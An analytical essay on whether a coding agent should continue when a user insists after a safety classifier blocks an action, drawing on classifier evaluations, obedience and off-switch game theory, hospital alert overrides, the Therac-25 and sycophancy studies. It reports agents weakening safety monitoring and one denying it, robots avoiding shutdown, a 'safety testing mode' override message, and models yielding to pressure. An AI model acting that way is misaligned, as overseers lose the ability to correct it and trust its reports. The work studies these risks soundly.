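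Standing permission is legitimate when it covers a type of action that the person can foresee, but some types are too broad for that. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. Since Python is a general programming language, such a command can do almost anything on the computer, including deleting files. The pattern looks harmless, and few of the users can have foreseen everything it allowed.

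Claude Code suspends most permissions of this kind in auto mode. It keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter, and drops those known to let the agent run arbitrary code. Anthropic admits that its list of permissions to drop will always be incomplete. Even a narrow permission can let through a destructive variant of an ordinary command. Users can have the classifier check every shell command, but this slows the agent down.

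Another feature makes standing permission easier to give. After auto mode has blocked several actions, Claude Code may offer to draft a list of trusted places and sometimes new rules, based on the project and the user's recent sessions. According to Anthropic, the user has to accept or discard the whole draft and can edit single entries only afterwards. This saves time and probably prevents many false alarms. But the offer comes when the user has grown tired of blocks, and a person who accepts a long draft may not have considered each entry. Their consent to an entry they never noticed is weak, but the classifier will still treat it as a rule.

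### Limits set by higher-ranking principals

A user can meet the other four conditions and still lack the final say. The Restatement requires an agent to follow its principal's instructions only if they are lawful. For AI agents, the developer and operator add their own limits.

How far a user can lift these limits depends on whom the safeguard protects and who put it there. If a prompt exists only to stop users from deleting their own files by accident, it's reasonable to let them dismiss it. A company's rule against deleting branches from the server protects everyone who works there, so a single employee can't waive it. Even a message from OpenAI can't override the rules at its highest level, called root. In one example from the 2025 edition, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" and tells the model to ignore all safety policies. The model should still refuse requests that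 break a root rule. OpenAI agrees that unrestricted models are useful for safety testing, but it doesn't want a message to be able to remove the restrictions on its public models.

A user's habits don't entitle an agent to ignore an explicit rule. Cornelißen reports that, under the new Model Spec, a preference the model infers from context never overrides an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. If the operator has told the agent to ask before each deletion, it still has to ask, even if the user has approved every deletion for a month.

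Monitoring is a special case because it protects people who may not be part of the conversation. The new Model Spec's section on human oversight requires models to stay correctable, to make errors and risks visible, and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. According to Mowshowitz, models should also report signs that oversight isn't working properly.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents later falsely denied doing so. The agents had no valid override, because a routine instruction doesn't mention the monitoring or permit anyone to weaken it. Even an explicit request to weaken it would have needed to come from someone with authority over a system that exists to supervise the agent for the whole company.

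In these cases, as in the repository example, the agent receives an ordinary request, finds that a further step would help, and wrongly treats the request as covering that step. A team may lose some work when an agent deletes a branch, but weakening the monitoring is more serious because it also makes it harder for anyone to notice the agent's next mistake.

### How well automatic reviewers judge consent

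Anthropic's classifier is better at recognising a dangerous action than at determining whether the user has authorised it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier treated a general request or an earlier approval as permission for the action. One such request was "clean up the PR", but tidying a PR (a pull request, or set of changes proposed for the main code) need not involve overwriting the history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct this, but found no version that did more good than harm.

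The problem is hard to fix because the classifier needs the user's messages to recognise a legitimate override, but it can also misread them. When Anthropic tested different inputs, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the agent's commands and none of the user's messages. But it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for, since it had no evidence of consent. Adding the agent's own messages and the results of its commands made the classifier worse at catching overstepping.

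Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of cases. One measures false alarms and another covers artificial data leaks. Only the third, made up of 52 real cases of overstepping, gives much indication of how the classifier handles doubtful consent. The classifier missed 17% of these cases, which Anthropic collected from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

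This collection method probably misses some illegitimate overrides. If an employee approved the deletion of a colleague's branch and nobody complained, the action wouldn't be among the 52, though it might well be among the 10,000 ordinary actions. The 17% is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifier accepts consent from someone without the authority to give it.

OpenAI published its own results in April 2026. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer catches.

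| Test of Codex Auto-review | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic cases of overstepping | 90.3% recall |
| Synthetic attacks through hidden instructions | 99.3% recall |
| The same attack test with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% recall |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench | 96.1% recall |

Codex's reviewer missed 9.7% of the synthetic cases of overstepping that OpenAI generated, while Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of cases involving real agents. This doesn't establish that Codex has the better reviewer, because ambiguous consent may be more common in real cases and Anthropic's sample is very small.

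Trębacz and colleagues obtained the 99.1% approval rate by comparing the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved in March, so it shows that the reviewer nearly always agrees with users. Some of those users will have approved commands without understanding them, and in those cases agreement isn't a good sign.

The figures for hidden instructions are more relevant to the repository example. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers recall from 99.3% to 90.2%, so recall in the added categories must be below 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That seems reasonable for a temporary file, but how serious a deletion is depends on whether anyone needs the data, which the reviewer may not be able to find out.

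MonitoringBench's scoring is lenient because it counts a whole run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, even if that action comes after another that has already done damage. All of these figures describe the April version of the reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user wanted, so newer versions may well do better.

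### Five replies in the repository example

Suppose the agent has found three old branches on the shared server and told the user about them, and the classifier has blocked the command to delete them. The table applies four of the conditions to five of the user's possible replies. Whether a higher-ranking principal has ruled out the deletion doesn't depend on the reply, so assume that none has.

| Reply | Authority over the branches | Names the action | Knows the risk | Covers this occasion |
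|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Just do it" | Not shown | No | Not shown | Yes |
| "Delete these three branches" | Not shown | Yes, if "these" is clear | Not shown | Yes |
| "I'm the administrator" | Claimed | No | Not shown | Unclear |
| An approval given an hour ago | As it was then | Only what it named | Possibly out of date | Only if nothing important has changed |
| An approval from someone who doesn't own the branches | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes |

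"Just do it" shows that the user is impatient, but the agent shouldn't treat it as a reason to retry the deletion. A useful response would name the three branches, explain that deleting them affects the whole team, and ask which ones the user wants to remove. The user can answer in a few seconds, and the answer makes the vague instruction specific enough for the classifier to assess.

"Delete these three branches" is much better, but in Claude Code "these" refers to a list in the agent's message, which the classifier isn't shown. The classifier might be able to identify the branches from the blocked command, unless that command selected them by a pattern, as in the real incident. The user would do better to type the names and add "from the server", since the reply could otherwise refer to local copies. The Codex reviewer is shown the agent's visible updates, so it could identify the branches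 from the list, but it would then depend on the agent having described them accurately. In either product, the reply doesn't show whether the branches are the user's to delete.

"I'm the administrator" describes the user but doesn't request anything. Even if it's true, it doesn't specify which branches the user wants to delete. It also may not entitle the user to discard other people's work, because the company decides whether an administrator's control over the server includes that. The agent might check the account's role on the server, which would be better evidence than the user's claim because the company assigned the role. A real administrator could also delete the branches from their own account, so neither the agent nor the classifier would have to take their word for it.

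An approval from an hour ago may still be valid. If the user approved deleting three named branches and the agent was busy until now, the delay alone doesn't cancel the approval. But a colleague may have added work to one of the branches since then. The agent should check for changes before it acts and ask again if it finds any, just as the bill-paying agent asks about new bank details. An earlier approval for different branches gives no permission to delete these. Treating it as if it did is one of the errors Anthropic found in its classifier.

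An approval from someone who doesn't own the branch is the hardest case for an automatic reviewer. A user might write, "Delete the branch new-search from the server. I know this removes it for everyone." The user has named the operation and the target and shown that they understand the effect, so the message would probably satisfy Claude Code's rule on deleting branches. The approval would still be illegitimate if the branch belonged to a colleague who hadn't agreed and nobody had given the user authority over it.

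If the agent has seen that someone else made the latest changes, it should tell the user and suggest asking that person. It could offer to draft the message, but it shouldn't contact the colleague on its own initiative. OpenAI's 2025 edition forbids such contact in a similar example about a user having difficulties with a peer. The agent could also suggest making a backup before anyone deletes the branch. That would make a mistake easier to repair, but the colleague would still have to agree to the deletion.

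## Whether the agent should continue when the user insists

A user who insists after a block is often right, because many blocks are false alarms. The agent should usually help such a user get a proper override, but it shouldn't treat repeating the demand as an override. If the block is soft and the action affects only the user's own files and is easy to undo, a clear request is enough for the agent to continue. If the action could destroy someone else's work, the agent should wait until a person with authority over that work agrees.

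### The case for obeying

The user set the task and usually owns the files, so the user has the right to make mistakes with them. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to delete an old draft from the programmer's own computer, a classifier blocks the command, and the programmer repeats the request, naming the file. If the agent still refuses, it substitutes its own guess for a decision by the person it works for. This argument applies only where the user has authority, so it is much weaker for branches on a shared server.

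Users also know things that aren't in the conversation. For example, three branches may look like a colleague's unfinished work when the team agreed over lunch to abandon them, and no classifier could learn that from the commands. If the user says "Maria and I agreed to drop these three" instead of "just do it", the agent has a reason to weigh and a name to check.

A false alarm also mostly affects the user. Anthropic describes the setback in auto mode as a single retry, since the agent reconsiders and usually finds another way. The setback is probably greater when the user insists, because by then the agent has often failed to find another way and the task can't proceed.

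A user who is stopped too often may also turn the safeguard off. According to Anthropic, in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had either used the mode that skips nearly all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

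That risk is a good reason to make overrides easy, but not a good reason for the agent to continue because the user insists. If asking twice were always enough to get past the agent and its safeguard, the safeguard might as well be switched off, except that the company would believe it was still working. A user's threat to turn the checks off also has no bearing on whether this particular deletion is safe.

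### The case for holding

People outside the conversation can't object to something they don't know about. A colleague whose branch the agent deletes from the server finds out afterwards, when it may be too late to recover it. The company trusted the user with access to the server, which is a fair argument for obeying them in everyday work, such as adding new code, but not for deleting what a colleague wrote.

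The safeguard may also belong to someone other than the user. If an operator has forbidden deletions from the server, an agent that continues is obeying the user over the operator, who has more authority. But operators often let users lift a block, and an agent that treated every block as final would ignore those operators' wishes too.

Another reason for the agent to hold off is that the user may not know about the problem that triggered the safeguard. The user asked the agent to delete old branches but may never have read the command, which selects them by a pattern and could match a branch that somebody changed this morning. This reason no longer applies once the agent has described the problem and the user has understood it. Repeating the warning after that adds nothing and may teach the user to skip it.

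Some harm is also permanent. If the agent waits and the block turns out to be a false alarm, it can still delete the branches tomorrow, but if it deletes them and the block was correct, they may be impossible to recover. Waiting is therefore usually safer. But if one of the branches contains a password that someone saved by accident, waiting gives a thief more time to find it. In that case, the agent would do better to quickly ask someone who can make the decision than to simply stop.

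### Obedience in a formal model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out mathematically when a robot, meaning any autonomous system, should follow an order. Its example is a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow but shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual driving.

In their model, a human and a robot want the same outcome, but only the human knows exactly what it is. Each possible action has a list of features, φ. For a deletion, these might be the disk space it frees and the amount of work it destroys. The human's preferences are a list of weights, θ, one for each feature, and the value of an action is the weighted sum θ·φ. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot decides whether to take it or a different one.

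The human sometimes orders the wrong action. Milli and colleagues assume that the human orders an action with probability proportional to exp(value/β), where β measures how error-prone the human is. The human almost always orders the best action when β is close to zero, and the orders become close to random as β gets very large.

They then compare a robot that always obeys with one that estimates θ from the orders so far and takes the action that looks best on that estimate. The difference in expected value is what they call the autonomy advantage:

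Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero. Milli and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the robot's assumptions are correct and it acts on the average of θ given all the evidence. Following the order is always one of the robot's options, so a robot that picks the best option can't do worse on average than one that obeys. They also prove that this robot obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. As it learns what a fallible human wants, it comes to follow only the orders that are right. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns, because each order is poorer evidence.

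The proofs that favour an agent relying on its own judgement assume that the robot has a correct model of the human. Milli and colleagues simulated what happens when that model is wrong. When it left out some of the features the human cared about, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When it included irrelevant features instead, the robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

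Suppose a user orders the agent to delete a branch because it contains a leaked password. If the agent's model accounts for lost work but not stolen passwords, the order will look like a mistake, and the better the agent reasons from that incomplete model, the more confidently it will refuse.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model is missing features that matter to the human. Their robot estimates the human's preferences, θ, by picking the value that makes the human's orders most likely. Given just one order, such a robot should nearly always agree with it. The robot therefore obeys every order for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks each time whether its own method would have chosen the same action. If the two often differ, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. They advise that robots should eventually decide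 for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

The advice to "err on the side of obedience" is hard to apply to a blocked agent. The model includes only one human, so a colleague's lost work counts only if the user cares about it. In the version that Milli and colleagues analyse in detail, each step is independent of the next, so a bad choice never causes permanent damage. The model also has no safeguard. When a company has put a block in place and a user wants to lift it, both have given the agent an instruction, and the advice doesn't settle which one to follow.

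The human in the model can also see everything the robot can see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, drops that assumption. An AI system in this game can either let a human switch it off or avoid shutdown, and each may know things the other doesn't. Even when the human is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome, the best joint strategy sometimes has the system avoid shutdown. Better communication never lowers the best result they can achieve together, but limited communication can make the system defer less. It is therefore worthwhile for a blocked agent to tell the user what the safeguard found, but a brief warning won't necessarily make deference the best policy.

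None of this justifies letting the agent decide that a block doesn't apply. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) replies to Milli and colleagues with a small game in which the robot's values may contain a programming error. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot count the −50 as a large gain, in which case it always gambles. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No game is worth more than 2, so the average result is negative whatever the human orders.

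Giving the human an off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to respond to it, because a robot with the error has no incentive to stop. But if the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it gambles. The result is 1 in the 90% of games where the robot works properly and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. If the robot can find a way to avoid the switch, the result is again a loss of 2.5.

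Carey chose the numbers to make a point, so they don't measure how often real systems fail. The argument still supports keeping the final check outside the agent. An agent that has misunderstood the task may also be too ready to read the user's impatience as permission. If the override goes through the safeguard, the agent's misreading alone cannot release the action.

### What insistence is worth as evidence

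An agent could treat a user's insistence as evidence that the block was a false alarm. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often users insist when an action is harmless than when it is dangerous. A user who is late for a train will write "just do it" whether or not the action would harm the branches, so the message is little evidence that the action is safe.

If a user repeats a demand without having learned anything new, the agent should give the repetition almost no extra weight, because real mistakes tend to persist. A user who mistakenly believes that the command affects only local copies will believe it just as firmly the tenth time. Ten identical orders would be much stronger evidence than one if the user's errors were independent, as they are in Milli and colleagues' model.

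Specific details are better evidence than insistence alone. If the user writes that deleting the branches will affect the whole team and that the work is already in the main code, they have probably thought about the risk. The agent may also be able to check the second claim by comparing the branches with the main code. Anger and urgency are harder to interpret, since they could come from a false alarm, a real emergency or someone trying to rush the agent past a correct block. Models sometimes give way to this pressure, even though it is weaker evidence than details.

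### How carefully people approve commands

Anthropic tested how well people recognise a dangerous command when an agent asks for permission to run it. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

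Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 cases, the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in only six did the tester stop one that the classifier would have allowed. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

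In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier in the year. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. When Claude presents a plan for a whole piece of work, people approve it only 61% of the time. Some of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted, so the difference doesn't measure how well people spot danger. It does suggest that people pay more attention to an overall plan than to the fiftieth request to run a command.

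Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a commercial interest in the classifier doing well. The testers also had less reason to be careful than real users, because the code wasn't theirs and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Programmers working on their own company's systems might stop considerably more than 13.6%. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to explain this way, since the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

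The study also tested something slightly different from insistence. Testers saw an ordinary prompt with no sign that anything was wrong, while a user who insists after a block knows that a safeguard stopped the command. Knowing this could make the user read the command more closely, or it could annoy them. Anthropic's figures don't show which is more common.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to normal work than the paid study, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs.

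In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison finds it entirely believable that constant requests for confirmation wear people out, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic warned in its earlier account of auto mode that someone who reviews every action carefully may do better than the classifier, and recommended careful human review for important shared systems. The agent can't tell from the word "yes" whether the user is such a careful reviewer.

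### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have much longer experience with overrides. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a bad interaction with another drug. The doctor can override most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

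Many of those overrides were correct. Reviewers who checked them against patients' records and medical guidelines judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. For allergy alerts, the share was never below 63.4%, but for alerts about drug interactions it ranged from 0% to 95%. A rule that treated all overrides alike would be wrong for some kinds of alert.

Even the doctors who override alerts most often may be right most of the time. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates in a group of American primary care practices and reviewed eight interaction alerts that each had overridden. They judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate. In a hospital study, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers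 chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts was probably higher.

In one intensive care study that Poly and colleagues describe, inappropriate overrides were associated with 16.5 cases of actual or potential drug harm per 100, compared with 2.74 per 100 for appropriate ones. Part of the gap probably comes from the definition, since reviewers are more likely to call an override inappropriate when the danger is real. Doctors most often justified an override by saying that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but Poly and colleagues found no confirmation that the doctors had done the monitoring. For the same reason, a coding agent should be cautious when a user who is about to leave for the day says "I'll keep an eye on it."

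Frequent false alarms also make overriding automatic. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians can get so used to overriding alerts that they overlook the ones that matter. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried the obvious remedy, making alerts harder to override, in a trial that began in 2006.

According to Penn Medicine, the trial involved nearly 2,000 clinicians and concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that increases the risk of bleeding when taken with it. For one group, the software blocked any order that combined the two drugs unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The other group had the hospital's usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians held off reordering the drug for at least ten minutes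 after 57.2% of alerts in the first group and 13.5% in the second.

The university's ethics board initially refused to allow the trial because the new block seemed so certain to work that it would be unfair to give anyone the usual procedure. The board later ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the first group had received necessary treatment late, though none of them came to harm. Some patients do need both drugs, but the trial counted a cancelled order as a success even when the patient needed the drug.

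The trial supports both sides of the argument about agents. A more demanding override made people reconsider, even though they could still go ahead, but it also delayed people who had been right the first time. The extra effort makes sense before an agent deletes something from a shared server, but not before every change it makes to a test file.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) traced the accidents to several causes, including faulty software and the removal of hardware protections that earlier machines had. The operators' ability to continue past an error also contributed, and it closely resembles a user telling an agent to carry on.

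After a serious error, the machine suspended treatment and the operator had to reset it completely. After an error the software treated as less serious, the machine only paused, and the operator could resume by pressing P for "proceed". *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, explains that operators could do this up to five times before the machine required a reset. Some error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual didn't explain. One clinic averaged 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

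At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine stopped after five seconds and its display indicated that the patient had received no dose. The operator pressed P to proceed, and the same thing happened. The operator proceeded four times in all before the machine suspended treatment. A technician from the manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, when a normal single dose is about 200. The patient died of her cancer that November. According to the autopsy, had she lived, the radiation damage would have required a hip replacement.

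In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, saw the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 out of 202 units delivered. She pressed P to deliver the rest. As Leveson and Turner recount, the patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died from complications of the overdose five months later.

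These operators made a reasonable decision given the information they had. Earlier errors had caused only delay, and the display indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, not too much. Leveson and Turner conclude that a manufacturer can't make operators responsible for checking safety without giving them some way to detect errors. A Claude Code user who sees only "Blocked by classifier" is better off than the Tyler operator because they can read the command, but the message is little more informative than "Malfunction 54".

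After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation regulator told the manufacturer to make the machine suspend treatment after a dose-rate error, which would have removed the option of pressing P to continue. The manufacturer instead reduced the number of times an operator could proceed from five to three. That limit did not stop the operator in Tyler, who needed to proceed only once. A limit on retries can reduce the damage from repeated attempts, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the next attempt is safe.

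An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same software fault that caused the Tyler overdoses. It also had separate hardware circuits that kept the beam off when the settings were wrong, so the fault blew fuses but injured nobody. Operators could not bypass those circuits by pressing a key. The equivalent for a shared repository is branch protection on the server.

The comparison is limited because a coding agent's mistakes usually destroy files, which can often be restored from a backup. The Therac-25's readings were also wrong, whereas a classifier may have accurate information even when it reaches the wrong conclusion and blocks an action. The accidents are best read as a warning against showing people many harmless alarms without usefully explaining the dangerous one.

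### When proceeding is worth the risk

A rough calculation can show how much a user's approval should count. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier example, Anthropic's classifier would flag 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones out of 100,000, so about 17% of its flags would be correct.

In the tester study, people approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, and in ordinary use, users approve 97% of prompts. If users decided what happens to every flagged action and approved at those rates, they would approve about 72 of the 83 dangerous actions and 388 of the 400 harmless ones. About 16% of the approved actions would still be dangerous.

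Whether the agent should continue depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the share of approved actions that are dangerous, H the harm from letting a dangerous action run, and C the harm from stopping a harmless one. Continuing does less harm on average than stopping only if p × H is less than (1 − p) × C. H must therefore be less than (1 − p)/p times C, or about 5.4 times C here.

The last row of the table assumes more careful users, who approve only 20% of the dangerous actions and still approve 97% of the harmless ones.

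| Out of 100,000 actions | Dangerous | Harmless | Dangerous share | Proceeding pays if the harm costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged actions | 83 | 400 | 17% | 4.8 needless stops |
| Approved by typical users | 72 | 388 | 16% | 5.4 needless stops |
| Approved by careful users | 17 | 388 | 4% | 23 needless stops |

Approval from a typical user barely changes the odds. Before the user answers, proceeding is the better choice if the harm would be less than 4.8 times as bad as a needless stop, and approval raises that limit only to 5.4. Typical users approve nearly everything, so their approval gives the agent almost no information. Approval from a careful user raises the limit to about 23, because careful users turn down most of the dangerous actions.

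The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate of one dangerous action in 1,000. If one action in 100 were dangerous, about 65% of the actions that typical users approved would be dangerous, and proceeding would be worthwhile only if the harm were less than about half as bad as a needless stop. If only one in 10,000 were dangerous, proceeding would be worthwhile as long as the harm were less than about 54 times as bad as a needless stop. An agent tidying a folder of temporary files shouldn't use the same base rate as an agent working on a company's live database.

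The other numbers come from different samples. The classifier's error rates come from Anthropic's internal data, the 86.4% from paid testers, and the 97% from all kinds of prompts in ordinary use. Users might approve fewer of the harmless actions that a classifier flags because those actions look dangerous, which would lower the limit. They might also read more carefully after a block, which would raise it. The 20% for careful users is only an illustration.

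The calculation also assumes that users are no better at spotting the dangerous actions that the classifier flags than the ones it misses. In Anthropic's study, which offers a partial check, testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (85.4%). This is almost the same as their overall rate, and using it would leave the limit at about 5.5.

Despite these uncertainties, the calculation suggests that the agent would do better to ask a question that the user can't answer without thinking, such as which of the three named branches to remove from the server, than to argue or give in. The answer may then be closer to a careful user's. The agent can also make a mistake easier to repair. If a needless stop wastes a minute, then on these figures a typical user's approval justifies the risk only when a mistake would take less than about five and a half minutes to repair, and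 a careful user's approval only when it would take less than about 23. Deleting a week of a colleague's work is far beyond either limit. If the agent first makes a backup that someone could restore in ten minutes, a careful user's approval would justify the risk, though a typical user's would not, and the colleague would still have to agree.

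## How user pressure changes what the agent does

An agent that has good reason to wait may still delete the branches once the user gets impatient. In conversation, users who keep pressing can often make a model abandon a correct position, although some models resist much better than others. Researchers have tested this less in agents that can take actions. In one large test, most agents obeyed an explicit order to stop even as a simulated user urged them to continue, but they were much worse at respecting less obvious limits.

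### Why models give way

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to defer to what the user wants or believes against its own assessment. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to training that aims to make models helpful and responsive but often also makes them too agreeable. The paper also cites experiments in which models trained on carefully filtered data were still sycophantic, so removing bad examples isn't enough to prevent it.

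An agent's training also rewards it for completing the task. After a block, both influences push the agent to continue. Deleting the branches would please the user and finish the job, while asking another question would do neither.

Training can also make a model more resistant, but perhaps only on the subjects it covers. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that models held their positions better against stereotypes than against false factual claims. It suggests this is because developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but don't train them to stand by a fact when a user keeps disputing it. If so, an agent might firmly refuse to help with a crime but have had little training in telling a friendly, legitimate user that a deletion has to wait.

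Users can pressure an agent by repeating the instruction, claiming authority, citing urgency, or using emotion and threats. In the repository example, the user might write "just do it" five times, say they run the server, mention a release in ten minutes, or say they'll be fired if the job isn't done. A distressed user deserves a kind reply, but none of these messages is evidence that the branches are safe to delete.

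### Yielding and updating

A model that changes its answer after an objection may have given in, or it may have noticed a mistake. The usual measure, called a flip rate, counts both. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated them using about 760,000 short replayed conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each conversation contained a question, an answer already given, a message from the user and a request to answer again. A matched control left out the user's message and kept everything else the same. The effect of the message is then:

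effect = share of answers changed with the message − share changed without it

The control matters because models change some answers even when nobody objects. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on the longer arithmetic problems.

Arithmetic also has right answers, so Huang and Zhang could tell whether each change was toward or away from the correct one. When the user asserted the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than correct ones. Sonnet was redoing the sums. Under most of the polite objections, between 70% and 91% of its replies contained written calculations, compared with 15% when nobody objected, and at least 84% of the replies with calculations under these objections ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, a difference that would be missed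 by measuring only how often each model changed its answer, since both would look sycophantic. When Haiku replied to the fairly confident message without written calculations, it switched answers 98% of the time.

A blocked agent can also redo its work. If a user's "just do it" prompts the agent to check who last changed the branches, the user's impatience was useful, whatever the agent finds.

The wording of an objection also matters, and its effect varies by model. On 240 moral questions, GPT-5 mini moved 38.1 points when a user asserted the opposite view and 4.7 points when a user challenged it mildly without asserting anything. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved more under the mild challenge (21.7 points) than under the assertion (13.1). Across ten models, how the models ranked under one kind of message was almost unrelated to how they ranked under the other. A company that tests its agent with a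 single phrase could therefore pick the wrong model.

User pressure also moved models nearly 40 points more on questions where they had been undecided than on ones they had always answered the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 25.5 points overall but by 91.7 on the ten questions where it was least decided, though Claude Opus 5 hardly moved at all. Huang and Zhang point out that an agent facing one ambiguous decision is more vulnerable. Whether "clean up the repository" includes the server is probably that kind of decision.

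Pulipaka and colleagues build the difference between yielding and updating into their scoring. One rule requires a model to keep a well-supported position when the user offers only insistence, distress or status. Another requires it to change position when the user supplies new facts or reasons. A test of a blocked agent could combine these rules with Huang and Zhang's control by running each scenario four times:

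| What the user does after the block | What the agent should do | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about continuing | Wait, or find a safer way | Persistence without pressure |
| Insists, with no new information | The same, and explain why | Yielding, if it fails more often than when the user says nothing |
| Supplies facts that the agent can check | Check them and reconsider | Stubbornness |
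| Gives a valid override | Go ahead | Refusal of a legitimate instruction |

If an agent deletes the branches as often when the user says nothing as when the user insists, pressure isn't causing the deletions, and training the agent to resist pressure wouldn't prevent them.

### Repeated demands

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, an early test of longer conversations. In each of its 500 five-turn conversations, the user follows prepared persuasion strategies. The benchmark measures how soon a model changes its position and how many times.

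Tang and colleagues extended the pressure to 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played a confidently mistaken user who responded to each of the tested model's replies. The conversations started from 100 questions that assumed a false fact and 100 that assumed a stereotype. The researchers counted a model as collapsed only if it stated the user's belief as a general truth in its own voice. The table gives the share of conversations in which each commercial model had collapsed by a given turn.

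| | False facts, turn 5 | False facts, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The columns for false facts include two to eight questions per model that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, including its own, which may have biased its score. A human annotator checked a sample of its verdicts and agreed with 88% of them.

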